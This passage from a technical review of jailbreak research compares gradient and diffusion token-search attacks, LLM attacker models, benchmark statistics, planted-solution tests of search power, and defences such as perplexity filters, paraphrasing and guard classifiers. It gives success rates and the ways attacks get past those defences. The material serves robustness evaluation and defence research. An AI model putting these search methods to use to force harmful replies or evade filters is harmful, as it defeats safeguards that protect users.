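*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (GCD; Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) keeps GCG's exact check of each candidate and replaces only the gradient shortlist, with tokens proposed by a diffusion model. GCD starts from 80 blank positions. At each step it picks 20 of them at random, takes the diffusion model's 32 likeliest tokens for each, and tests 64 of the resulting 640 candidates. The target model can't process blanks, so the diffusion model fills in the remaining ones with one quick prediction before the target computes the loss. GCD then keeps the best candidate's new token and discards the tokens that filled the other blanks.

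Over 800 steps, the attack evaluates the target model about 51,000 times, a fifth of GCG's 256,000. However, the texts are longer and the diffusion model needs its own passes. The attacker needs the target's output probabilities but not its weights.

| Success rate | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4% | 4% | 52% | 4% |
| GCG | 0% | 69% | 77% | 4% |
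| PAIR | 4% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| TAP | 6% | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Inpainting | 23% | 85% | 90% | 29% |
| GCD | 85% | 98% | 100% | 71% |

GCD leads on every model, but the test had only 48 requests, and several details of the comparison favour GCD. After its first success, GCD keeps running until it has at least eight candidates, and two other language models help choose the final one. Each attack had one hour, while Chao and colleagues needed 1.8 hours for a full GCG run. Turbal and colleagues also compressed the targets' weights to 4 bits. GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B was zero with compression and 25% without it, a difference they attribute to compression making the gradient less accurate.

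On Mistral, PAIR did worse than sending the request unchanged. The difference is five requests out of 48, so it could be chance. Rewriting can also weaken a request, and then the model's answer doesn't count as a successful attack.

### When the attacker is weaker than its target

Chao and colleagues tried three attacker models against Vicuna. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5, the largest, on only 69%. They suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training made it a less effective attacker.

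Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples until they stopped refusing. They then ran PAIR, TAP and two other rewriting attacks on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 50 requests per pair, and kept the best attack's result for each pair. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found that an attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score.

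For a single target, the success rate depends on the gap between the two scores. With logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches a share between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, they define the gap as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and fit logit(success rate) = k·δ + b. The median fit across targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which gives these predictions:

| Target's exam score | Attacker scoring 40% | Attacker scoring 60% |
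|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 48% |
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 5% | 17% |
| 80% | 2% | 8% |

If an evaluator kept the same 60% attacker while the targets improved from 50% to 80%, attack success would fall from 48% to 8%. That could look like progress in safety training, though the formula doesn't include it. A weaker attacker would lower the rates further, so part of any low rate would reflect the evaluator's choice of attacker model.

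Capable models often come from developers who also do more safety training, so the exam score may partly reflect that training. Safety training can clearly matter on its own, since four early Llama models, including Llama 2, resisted far more capable attackers. PAIR's failure on Llama 2 therefore wasn't due only to a weak attacker. Panfilov and colleagues left Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B out of the median fit because of this resistance.

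The exam score can also understate the ability of an attacker trained for the task. In ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-Red and the GPT-5.5 model it started from did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained against one target often transfer poorly to newer ones, so this advantage may not last.

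## Fourteen token-search methods compared at equal compute

Most comparisons of token-search methods come from the developers of one of them, who also choose the models, requests, budget and judge. Ben-Tov and Sharif used their software framework, *TROPT*, to run 14 methods under the same conditions. PAL and MAC, two variants of GCG, reached the lowest losses. RAL, which replaces PAL's gradient with random numbers, did about as well as GCG.

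Each method attacked four open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B) with 15 harmful requests per model and three different random seeds per request. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, including the starting suffix. That makes 180 runs per method and 2,520 in total. Each run could change 20 tokens after the request to lower the token-forcing loss, and could use at most 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, roughly what a full GCG run takes on these models.

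Seven of the methods use a gradient to choose token swaps, including HotFlip, AutoPrompt and GCG. GBDA and PEZ use a continuous relaxation of the tokens. RAL, QCG and a plain random search make random changes and check the loss. BEAST and AdvDecoding write the suffix from left to right with a beam search, taking likely next tokens from a language model.

### Mean rank and the critical difference

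Some target texts are much easier to force than others, so an average of raw losses would depend mostly on the hardest ones. *TROPT* therefore ranks the methods from 1 to 14 within each task, by the lowest loss each reached, and averages the ranks over all tasks. If the methods were equally good, each would average about 7.5.

Here is an invented example with three methods and three tasks.

| | Loss, task 1 | Loss, task 2 | Loss, task 3 | Mean loss | Mean rank |
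|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.23 | 2.0 |
| Method B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| Method C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 2.7 |

Method A has a better mean rank than Method C but a worse mean loss, because of one bad run. Ranks limit the effect of such runs, but they don't show how far apart the methods are. Losses of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 give the same ranks as losses of 0.1, 2 and 5.

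Equally good methods will still differ in mean rank by chance. The critical difference is the gap above which the benchmark treats two methods as really different, at the 5% level and allowing for all 91 pairs of methods:

CD = q × √(K(K + 1) / 6N)

K is the number of methods, N is the number of tasks, and q is a constant, about 3.35 for 14 methods. With 180 tasks, this gives 1.48.

The formula assumes the tasks are independent. Three seeds on the same request and model probably produce similar rankings, so 180 likely overstates the number of independent tasks. Counting each request-model pair once gives 60 tasks and a critical difference of about 2.6.

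### PAL and MAC ahead of GCG

The table shows the approximate mean ranks of four methods and the estimated number of steps each can take with the compute of a 500-step GCG run, counting a gradient as three forward passes.

| | Source of the shortlist | Candidates per step | Steps | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | gradient | 128 | about 1,970 | 3 |
| MAC | gradient, mixed with earlier ones | 256 | about 990 | 3.5 |
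| GCG | gradient | 512 | 500 | 4.5 |
| RAL | random numbers | 32 | about 8,000 | 5 |

PAL is designed to attack a hosted model using gradients from a different, open model. Ben-Tov and Sharif had the weights of every target, so they took the gradient from the target itself, which reduced PAL to GCG with some changes to how it samples candidates. MAC uses momentum to carry over part of the gradient from earlier steps, which presumably smooths out errors that come from a single suffix.

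PAL's lead over GCG is only just above the 1.48 threshold and would fall short of the stricter one for 60 tasks. A second benchmark makes chance a less likely explanation. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the same 14 methods on four embedding models of the kind search engines use, looking for text that makes a planted passage appear in the top results. PAL averaged 2.31, MAC 2.48 and GCG 3.14. These gaps are well below that benchmark's critical difference of 2.03, but the order is the same as in the first benchmark.

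McPAL, which combines PAL's settings with MAC's momentum in a few lines of code, ranked first in both benchmarks. In the new ranking of 15 methods, its average rank on the chatbots was 3.26, compared with 3.49 for PAL and 4.03 for MAC, though the three are statistically tied.

HotFlip came last by more than the critical difference. The version tested takes the candidate ranked highest by the gradient at each step and never checks the exact loss. RAL checks the loss without using a gradient and did far better, so checking candidates seems to matter more than using a gradient to propose them.

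GBDA, PEZ and the two beam searches trailed most of the others. The beam searches did so partly because they stop early, using less than a tenth of the allowed compute. BEAST keeps 15 partial suffixes and tries 15 continuations of each, so a 20-token suffix takes about 4,500 evaluations, compared with 256,000 for GCG. It can't go back and revise earlier tokens. An attacker with the full budget could restart BEAST more than 50 times and keep the best suffix, but the benchmark didn't test this.

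Comparing the methods at lower budgets removes some of this disadvantage, and the beam searches rank higher there, though still behind PAL, MAC and RAL. PAL ranked first at 10¹⁶, 3 × 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOPs as well as at the full cap, but these results come from the same runs, so they aren't independent confirmations. The ranking at 10¹⁷ FLOPs had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking at the cap, compared with only 0.58 at 10¹⁶. A budget of 10¹⁶ FLOPs allows about 17 steps of GCG, too few to replace every token in the suffix once.

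### What PAL and RAL show about the gradient

PAL's mean rank is about two places better than RAL's, but the gap can't be attributed to the gradient alone because PAL also checks 128 candidates per step, while RAL checks 32.

Invented numbers make RAL's near-tie with GCG easier to interpret. Suppose 1% of the swaps on a gradient shortlist lower the loss, compared with 0.2% of random swaps. The table shows what each method gets from checking 512 candidates.

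| | Steps | Chance that a step finds a better suffix | Expected improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 512 per step | 1 | 99% | 1.0 |
| PAL, 128 per step | 4 | 72% | 2.9 |
| RAL, 32 per step | 16 | 6% | 1.0 |

In this example the gradient makes each candidate five times as likely to help, yet RAL still matches GCG. GCG spends the advantage by checking hundreds more candidates after it has probably already found an improvement. PAL does better because it moves on sooner. (The count ignores the size of the improvements. GCG picks the best of several good swaps, so its single improvement is probably larger than one of RAL's.)

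If PAL checked 32 candidates per step, it would find 4.4 improvements on average in this example, compared with 1.0 for RAL. The missing experiment would therefore compare a gradient shortlist with a random one, using the same number of candidates and the same FLOPs. The results so far fit the earlier tests on Llama 2, where GCG beat random swaps. The gradient seems to help, but a badly chosen number of candidates can cancel the benefit.

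RAL also doesn't need the target model's weights, but it does need the model's probabilities for a target text the attacker chooses. Hosted chatbots seldom provide these, so attackers usually can't use RAL to run a search as good as GCG against a commercial service.

### Why FLOPs are a fairer unit than steps or seconds

If every method ran for the same number of steps, GCG would use about four times as much compute as PAL and 16 times as much as RAL, so the comparison would favour whichever method does the most work per step.

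Running time depends on the software as well as the hardware. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their own version of GCG with nanoGCG, a popular implementation, using the same settings, model and graphics card. Their version took about 60 minutes to run 500 steps, while nanoGCG took 149, partly because it repeatedly clears the card's memory. With a one-hour limit, nanoGCG would have finished only about 200 steps, and an evaluator might have concluded that it was a weaker algorithm.

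Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, argue for measuring compute in total FLOPs because the count doesn't depend on hardware. Their total includes everything the attack runs, such as a second model that writes prompts or a judge used during the attack. *TROPT* counts the same way, so AdvDecoding's FLOPs include those of the extra language model that proposes its tokens.

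The compute count is still an estimate that depends on the evaluator's choices. One choice is whether to account for caching, which lets a model reuse stored results for the fixed part of the prompt. If a prompt has 40 fixed tokens, followed by 20 suffix tokens and 10 target tokens, a forward pass processes 70 tokens without caching and 30 with it. Ignoring caching therefore makes attacks with long fixed prompts appear to use much more compute. The evaluator must also decide whether to count all of Gemma-4-26B's weights, since the model uses only some of them for each token.

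FLOPs also leave out things that matter to an attacker:

- **Memory.** Ben-Tov and Sharif ran three of the models on a card with 48 GB and needed one with 80 GB for Gemma-4-26B.
- **Waiting.** A graphics card can check GCG's 512 candidates in parallel, but each of RAL's 8,000 steps has to wait for the one before. RAL may take longer for the same FLOPs.
- **Queries.** GCG, PAL and RAL all run the model on about 250,000 candidates in this budget. An attacker who sends them to someone else's service would probably hit a limit long before that.
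- **Tuning.** Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly used each method's published settings and didn't tune them for each model. For QCG, they cut the candidates per step from 8,192 to 1,024 to save compute. Another choice of settings could move a method several places.

The FLOP count also omits work done before the attack starts. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero FLOPs. This matters for their own comparison, in which PRS, a random search that places the request inside a handwritten template, succeeded on an average of 89% of requests across ten open models, compared with 28% for GCG.

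*TROPT* tests the same template on Gemma-3-12B. A meaningless suffix of twenty exclamation marks had an average success score of 2% on its own and 72% inside the template. Optimising the suffix added at most about 6 points when the search used one request at a time. PRS's lead over GCG may therefore come much more from the human-written template than from the random search, and PRS's FLOP count doesn't include the work of writing it. The ranking of 14 methods avoids this problem because no method uses a template.

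### Target text and token position

The target text can matter more than the search. Ben-Tov and Sharif fixed the search to MAC on Gemma-3-12B and changed other parts of the attack one at a time. They scored how well each suffix worked on 100 requests the search hadn't used. Replacing the standard agreeable opening with the start of an answer from a copy of Gemma with its refusals removed raised the median score more than 1.5-fold. Changing the loss function brought no consistent gain. Comparing losses wouldn't show the effect of the target text, since each loss measures the probability of a different text.

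In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) moved GCG's tokens to the start of the user's message. They ran the search on 100 requests with five open models, once with the tokens before the request and once with them after it. They also tried each finished string in the other position, and counted a request as broken if either placement worked.

| Success rate | Optimised before the request | Either place | Optimised after the request | Either place |
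|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Neither the suffix nor the prefix position works best for every model. With the usual suffix, Qwen2.5 looks about half as vulnerable as Mistral, with attack success rates of 45% and 94%, but with a prefix the rates are only 11 points apart. Testing the finished string in a second position requires one more model response, which takes very little compute compared with a GCG run, and it raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%.

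Position had a larger effect when Eddoubi and colleagues used strings optimised on one model against another. Suffixes from the four other models worked on Vicuna for 15% to 25% of requests when placed after the request, and for 52% to 73% when success in either position counted. Strings optimised as prefixes worked on Vicuna 48% to 54% of the time, whichever model they came from. These similar rates suggest that Vicuna may answer about half of these requests whenever unrelated text comes first, in which case the optimisation adds little. A control with random tokens before the request would settle this, but the study doesn't report one.

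### Seeds and judges

The test against nanoGCG also shows roughly how much two runs can differ by chance. Both programs ran the same algorithm with the same seeds on 45 tasks. Their average final losses were 0.597 and 0.633, and the *TROPT* version did better on 25 tasks. A fair coin flipped 45 times would come up heads at least 25 times about 28% of the time. If one of the programs had been presented as a new method, these results would have looked like a small improvement.

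Evaluators usually average over seeds, while an attacker would keep the best result. Keeping the best of three seeds gives a higher success rate but uses three times the compute, so it should be compared with other methods at that larger budget.

Ranking methods by loss avoids a judge's errors, and the ranking seems to carry over to actual answers. Across the 14 methods, the correlation between mean rank by loss and average judged success had a magnitude of 0.90. This correlation is between averages over many runs, so it may not hold for each model or run. Boreiko and colleagues saw Gemma 7B quickly give the target's opening a high probability and then refuse immediately afterward. Their random search succeeded on only 46% of requests on this model, compared with at least 82% on each of the other nine. A ranking by loss on the opening would not have shown this.

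The judge's instructions can also change the measured success rate substantially. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers by hand and gave Llama 3 70B two different sets of instructions for judging them. With one set, it missed 6% of the real successes and wrongly accepted 10% of the failures. With the other, it missed 42% and wrongly accepted 3%. If an attack really succeeds half the time, the measured success rate would be 52% with the first set and about 31% with the second.

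### Success as a curve against budget

Boreiko and colleagues plot each attack's success rate against the FLOPs it has used, which can reveal differences that a single success rate hides. In one experiment, they adapted PRS to attack Llama 2 7B behind a filter that blocks improbable text. One version of the filter used the frequency of token pairs in a large body of text, and the other used Llama 2's own probabilities. The attack succeeded on 62% of 50 requests with either filter, but the median compute was 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs with the token-pair filter and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ with the Llama 2 filter, 4.5 times as much. An evaluator who stopped every attack at 10¹⁷ FLOPs would probably have rated the Llama 2 filter as much stronger.

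The next table is invented. It shows two attacks on the same 100 requests.

| Budget per request (FLOPs) | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 20% | 2% |
| 10¹⁶ | 38% | 15% |
| 10¹⁷ | 42% | 45% |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 43% | 68% |

A is more than twice as successful as B at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, but B is clearly ahead at the largest budget. At 10¹⁷ they are effectively tied, because each rate is based on 100 requests and is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A's success rate has almost leveled off by then, so more compute would help it little. B's is still rising at the largest budget, so 68% is a lower bound on its success rate against this model. The choice of compute budget therefore affects which attack appears stronger and how robust the model appears.

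The compute total has to include failed runs. Suppose A's 43 successes took 10¹⁶ FLOPs each on average, and the other 57 runs each used the full budget of 3 × 10¹⁷. Counting only the successful runs gives 10¹⁶ FLOPs per broken request. Dividing the compute from all 100 runs by the 43 successes gives about 4 × 10¹⁷, which is 40 times as much.

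## Searches tested where a successful input is known to exist

Comparisons at equal compute rank attacks against each other, but they don't show how many vulnerable cases the best attack misses. If it breaks 68 requests out of 100, the other 32 may have no working input, or each may have one that the search didn't reach. To measure the misses, an evaluator can build or find problems known to have a solution and run the attack on them without revealing it. Any solution the attack finds counts, including one the evaluator didn't know about. The share of problems solved estimates the attack's search power.

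Zimmermann and colleagues alter an image classifier so that a successful input is known to exist. For each photograph, they keep every layer except the last and train a new last layer with only two labels, one for copies of the photograph with small random changes and the other for copies at the edge of the allowed region. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge copy is an adversarial image within the attacker's limits. They then run the evaluation's own attack on the altered classifier, and the evaluation passes if the attack succeeds at least 95% of the time. Eleven of the thirteen published image-defence evaluations they tested failed.

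In one evaluation, the attack solved 4% of the planted problems. The code had a mistake that let part of the model change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack solved all of them. It also cut the real defence's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, searched for existing adversarial images by brute force, without changing the model. Testing every change to 3,072 pixel values is infeasible, so they tested a grid of points in a slice of the allowed region with one to six dimensions. With six dimensions and nine values along each, the grid has at most 531,441 points. They also sampled the slice at random and ran PGD inside it. On an undefended classifier, PGD with 10 or more restarts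 found every vulnerable image that any of the methods found. On a classifier with the k-Winners-Take-All defence, a single PGD run found 63% of such images and the grid found 95%. The defence had made existing adversarial images harder to find by gradient.

### Brute force on GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues adapted this method to text in a 2023 study. Their text attacks had mostly failed on Vicuna, and they wanted to know whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak. They ran the test on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, because brute force takes a lot of compute.

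Carlini and colleagues started with short pieces of text from Wikipedia. In front of each piece, they put every possible sequence of a given number of tokens, or a million random ones if there were too many, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. After "Barack", for example, the model almost always writes "Obama", but if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", it will probably write a closing bracket. For each piece, they chose the rarest output they had seen as the target, which appeared for about one in a million sequences. The attacker gets the piece of text and the target, and has to find a sequence that produces the target.

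The researchers built eight sets of problems, which vary in target length and in the number of tokens the attacker controls (2, 5, 10 or 20). They tried the two text attacks from the Vicuna experiment: ARCA, which swaps tokens, and GBDA, which relaxes them into mixtures. When both did badly, they gave the attacks up to ten times as many tokens as the problem required.

| Tokens the attack could use | Problems solved by ARCA | Problems solved by GBDA |
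|---|---|---|
| As many as the problem required | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Solutions to these problems are a small share of all sequences, but there are many of them. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so ten free positions allow about 10⁴⁷ sequences. If one in a million works, there are about 10⁴¹ solutions. Random guessing is therefore a reasonable baseline. At that frequency, 256,000 guesses, the number of candidates in a full GCG run, would solve about 23% of problems. A search that tests as many candidates and gets useful information from the gradient should do better.

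Carlini and colleagues concluded that the text attacks of the time were too weak to distinguish robust models from vulnerable ones, so the attacks' failure on Vicuna wasn't evidence that its safety training worked. They added that the attacks largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for. The test is harder because fixed text separates the attacker's input from the output they have to control. They recommended that any attack pass such a test before evaluators rely on it. The result covers only the attacks available in mid-2023, before GCG.

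### Forcing ten random tokens

The random-target experiment in *Claudini* (2026) tests newer attacks on a task where a solution should exist for a different reason. The attacker has to make a model write ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, and controls a 15-token suffix that is the only text in the message. A solution should exist because the attacker can put the ten tokens in the suffix and use the remaining five to tell the model to repeat them. The targets are random so that a search can't benefit from their meaning. The budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs allows roughly 500 steps of GCG on a model with 7 billion parameters.

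The researchers gave an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 published attacks and had it write, test and revise new search algorithms. For comparison, they automatically tuned each of the 25 best published methods for 100 trials. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the best tuned method reached a loss of 1.41 on the targets used for tuning. The agent got below that on its sixth experiment and eventually reached 0.12.

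These losses seem to be averages per target token, unlike the sum used earlier in this report. A model that gave equal probability to all of its roughly 150,000 tokens would have an average loss of 11.9, and the weakest published methods have losses of about 18. If so, a loss of 1.41 means a typical probability of 24% per token, or less than one in a million for all ten target tokens together. A loss of 0.12 means 89% per token and 30% for all ten.

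The next table gives results on Qwen-2.5-7B for new random targets that neither the agent nor the tuning program had seen.

| Method | Average loss | Approximate chance of all ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, published settings | 7.62 | 10⁻³³ |
| Best published method, tuned | 2.24 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Agent-designed method | 0.26 | 7% |
| Search that starts from the target | 0.04 | 67% |

The last row comes from another agent, GPT-5.5, which found within eight attempts that it could put the target text in the starting suffix. The researchers excluded this from the main comparison because they wanted better search algorithms, and this only exploits the form of the task. But it shows that inputs with a loss of about 0.04 exist. The tuned method stopped at a much higher loss, and GCG at a higher one still, so neither result is much evidence of how hard the model is to force.

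The winning algorithm isn't very new. It relaxes each position into a mixture of tokens and optimises several suffixes in parallel, narrowing the mixtures as the model gets more of the target right. It also uses a milder version of Li, Guo and colleagues' change to the backward pass. Their variant of GCG, called I-GCG in the paper, was the best of the tuned methods. The agent relied heavily on the earlier attacks, and when it started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12.

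The advantage also depends on the model. Averaged over five models, the agent-designed method had a loss of 1.85 on new targets, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. On Llama 2 7B, however, the agent's method had a loss of 4.49, worse than tuned GCG at 3.05, although the agent had used Llama 2 during development. Both losses are far above zero. The shortcut's result was on Qwen, so five tokens may not be enough to make Llama 2 repeat a random string. If they are, every search in the comparison missed easy solutions on Llama 2.

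### What a failed search shows

Search power gives a way to work out how much a failure should change an evaluator's mind. Let π be the probability, before the attack, that a successful input exists, and let w be the search power. If no input exists, the search always fails. If one exists, it fails with probability 1 − w. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a successful input exists after a failed search is

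π(1 − w) / (π(1 − w) + 1 − π)

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 cases and 500 of them have a successful input. A search with 20% power succeeds on 100 of those 500 and misses 400. It also fails on the 500 cases with no successful input, so 400 of its 900 failures, or 44%, are vulnerable cases. A search with 95% power misses only 25, so 25 of its 525 failures, or 5%, are vulnerable cases.

This table gives the probability that a successful input exists after a failed search, for three starting probabilities.

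| Search power | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| 20% | 8% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |

If ARCA had the same 11% power on some model that it had on GPT-2, its failure would lower the probability that a successful input exists only from 50% to 47%. For open chatbots with ordinary safety training, 50% is probably too low a starting probability. Functional homotopy found working suffixes for 99.5% of requests on Llama 2, a model that many attacks had failed to break. If an evaluator starts at 90%, a failed search with 95% power still leaves a 31% probability that a successful input exists.

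The same reasoning applies to a success rate over many requests. If a search has 20% power and breaks 10% of the requests, about 50% of the requests are vulnerable, because the search breaks only about a fifth of the vulnerable ones.

Repeating a weak search makes it more powerful only if later runs solve cases that earlier runs missed. An evaluator can check this by running the search repeatedly on problems planted with a known solution.

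The estimate of power also has error. A search that solves 19 of 20 planted problems has an estimated power of 95%, but its true power could plausibly be as low as 75%. In that case, if the chance that a successful input exists was 50% before the search, it would still be 20% after the search failed, four times the figure in the table.

### Are planted problems like natural ones?

This calculation assumes that a search is as likely to solve the real problem as the planted one, which was far from true for GPT-2. In the experiment with toxic phrases, ARCA succeeded on 84% of GPT-2 cases when its tokens came after the question. If it had solved only 11% of the solvable cases, as on the planted problems, the share of vulnerable cases would be 84% divided by 11%, or about 760%, which is impossible. Even its best planted score, 30.6%, would imply 275%. The planted problems must have been much harder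 for ARCA than the natural ones, probably because Carlini and colleagues had chosen the rarest outputs as targets.

They give two replies to this kind of objection. The first is that a brute-force search over all prompts would always pass, so any failure reveals a weakness in the attack. This is right, but it shows only that the attack can miss solutions, not how often it misses natural ones. The second is that GPT-2 is easier to attack than an aligned chatbot, so an attack that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to succeed on the chatbot. That holds for equally rare targets, but it may be much easier to make an aligned chatbot begin a reply with an ordinary agreeable sentence than to make GPT-2 write its rarest output.

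Planted problems can also be too easy. Brute force can confirm only solutions common enough to turn up in about a million tries, and a jailbreak suffix may be far rarer. For one image defence, Zimmermann and colleagues found that random sampling alone solved more than 75% of the planted problems, and that the defence's original evaluation passed the test despite being flawed.

Zimmermann and colleagues address this by adjusting the difficulty. The evaluator starts with the hardest version of the planted problem and makes it easier until the attack solves nearly all cases. If no version gives a nearly perfect score, the attack fails the test. Otherwise, the evaluator runs a random search on that version with about as many queries, and trusts the attack only if it does much better than the random search. For one defence, Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks at different difficulties.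 As the planted problems got harder, the scores of two attacks fell and the third stayed at 100%. On the real defence, the first two attacks left the model with accuracies of 32.32% and 8.16%, and the third left it with 0.71%. In this case at least, the attack that did best on the harder planted problems also did best on the natural one.

The test results mostly matched the soundness of the evaluations across all thirteen defences. Two flawed evaluations passed, one because its planted problems were too easy and the other because the attack worked but the evaluators had aimed it at the wrong label, which the test can't detect. Four improved attacks failed the test even though they had already broken the real defences. Failing the test is therefore a reason to doubt an attack's failures, but not its successes.

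Random targets make the task harder than a jailbreak in one way and easier in another. A random string is a much less likely reply than a normal sentence, but the model has no safety training against repeating random strings, and the attacker's suffix is the only text in the message. *Claudini* reports that skill on random targets carried over to a real task. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best agent-designed methods made the model write a chosen word in 100% of cases, against 82% for the best tuned older method. The search that started from the target did worse than that older method. These results support using random targets to choose between search algorithms, but they don't provide a way to convert a loss on random targets into a power on jailbreaks.

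Power measured on one model also does not apply to another. ADC, the relaxation method on which the agent built its best algorithm, had an average loss of 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B with its published settings and 8.62 on Qwen-2.5-7B, with the same task, budget and suffix length. An evaluator who had tested ADC's power only on Gemma would have badly misjudged what its failures on Qwen meant. The planted problems therefore have to use the model under evaluation or an altered copy of it.

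An evaluator can also test a search without planting a solution, by using natural cases that another attack has already solved. Wang and colleagues ran GCG and functional homotopy on the same 200 requests for Llama 2 and Llama 3. On Llama 2, at least 99.5% of the requests had a working suffix, and GCG found one for 63.5% in 1,000 steps, so its power was about 64%, or about 70% using the paper's other GCG figure. On Llama 3, GCG solved 59% of the requests and functional homotopy solved 76.5%. GCG's power there was between 59%, if every request had a working suffix, and 77%, if only 76.5% did. If a working suffix was as likely as not to exist beforehand, a failed GCG run on Llama 3 would leave a 19% to 29% chance that one exists.

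## Defences that looked strong until the attack changed

A weak search can also make a defence look strong. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested several simple defences against GCG soon after its release, and two of them worked much better than similar defences had for images. They couldn't tell whether the defences were strong or the token search was weak. Most of the evidence since then suggests the search was weak.

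### Filtering, paraphrasing and training

One defence was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and its logarithm is the average negative log-probability per token. A sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.2 has a log-perplexity of 1.6, while a string of unrelated word pieces with a probability of one in a million each has 13.8. The filter blocks any prompt that scores higher than every plain request in AdvBench. A stricter version applies a similar test to each stretch of ten tokens. Without a filter, GCG succeeded on 79% of requests on Vicuna 7B and 96% on Guanaco 7B, but none of its suffixes for those models got past either version.

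Jain and colleagues then adapted the attack by adding perplexity to the loss:

L = (1 − α) × L_target + α × L_perplexity

Here L_target is the token-forcing loss, and α sets the weight on fluent text in the search. With α at 0.1, nearly all suffixes passed the first filter, but only 20% passed the stricter one. With a larger α, the attack did worse than sending the request with no suffix. The best variant, which used a ten-token suffix, succeeded 52% of the time and passed the stricter filter 32% of the time. If the two were independent, about 17% of attempts would do both.

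An attacker can adjust thousands of values in a photograph by small amounts until the image satisfies two goals at once. GCG has 20 tokens and swaps them one at a time, and a swap that helps with one goal often hurts the other. But the stricter version of the filter also blocked about 9% of ordinary instructions.

In the second defence, GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt before the chatbot read it. The attack success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix, and on Guanaco from 96% to 33%, against 31% with no suffix. The quality of answers to harmless requests fell by roughly 10% to 15%. To test whether an attacker could get around this defence, Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 7B Chat as the paraphraser, ran GCG on it, and found an input that made it return a ten-token adversarial string unchanged. The attack is therefore possible for someone with the paraphraser's weights,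 though this is a single example.

They couldn't really test adversarial training. It needs fresh attacks at every training step, and one GCG string can take hours to find, so they trained on hostile prompts that people had written. GCG still succeeded on 95% to 96% of requests, compared with 96% before. (The later methods that train on small embedding changes avoid this expense.)

Jain and colleagues limited the attacker to 513,000 model evaluations, the number a GCG run on two models takes. They argued that limiting computation suits text better than limiting how far the input may change, since nobody inspects a prompt by eye. They estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. That fits a comparison with an image attack that takes a single gradient, but against the 20-step attack on a CIFAR-10 photograph, the ratio was about 4,300. They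 left open whether researchers could build much better text optimisers. Such optimisers would make language-model security resemble that of image classifiers, where defences rarely last.

### The same kind of filter against fluent text

An attacker can pass a perplexity filter without a better optimiser by starting the search from fluent text. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) retested seven defences on Vicuna 7B, including a perplexity filter that checks stretches of 16 tokens. Their main attack is a genetic search, which repeatedly varies a population of prompts and keeps the best. It builds each prompt from ready-made sentences, so it never has to trade off fluency against success.

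With no defence, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. With the filter or any of four other defences, the rate stayed within measurement error of that figure. A sixth defence, which queries the model several times on slightly garbled copies of the prompt and takes a vote, lowered it to 65%. Only a guard classifier, a separate model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, made a large difference, cutting the rate to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then switched to an attacker model that rewrites its own prompts. With a thirtieth of the search budget, it got past the guard on 19% of requests.

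Other attacks do even better against this kind of guard. According to *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), an attack called AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 98% of the time against an unprotected agent and 97.9% of the time when the guard model Llama Guard 3 was added. The guard lowered the success rate of a second attack, X-Teaming, from 50% to 39.9%. A guard's measured strength can therefore range from nearly perfect to nearly zero, depending on the attack.

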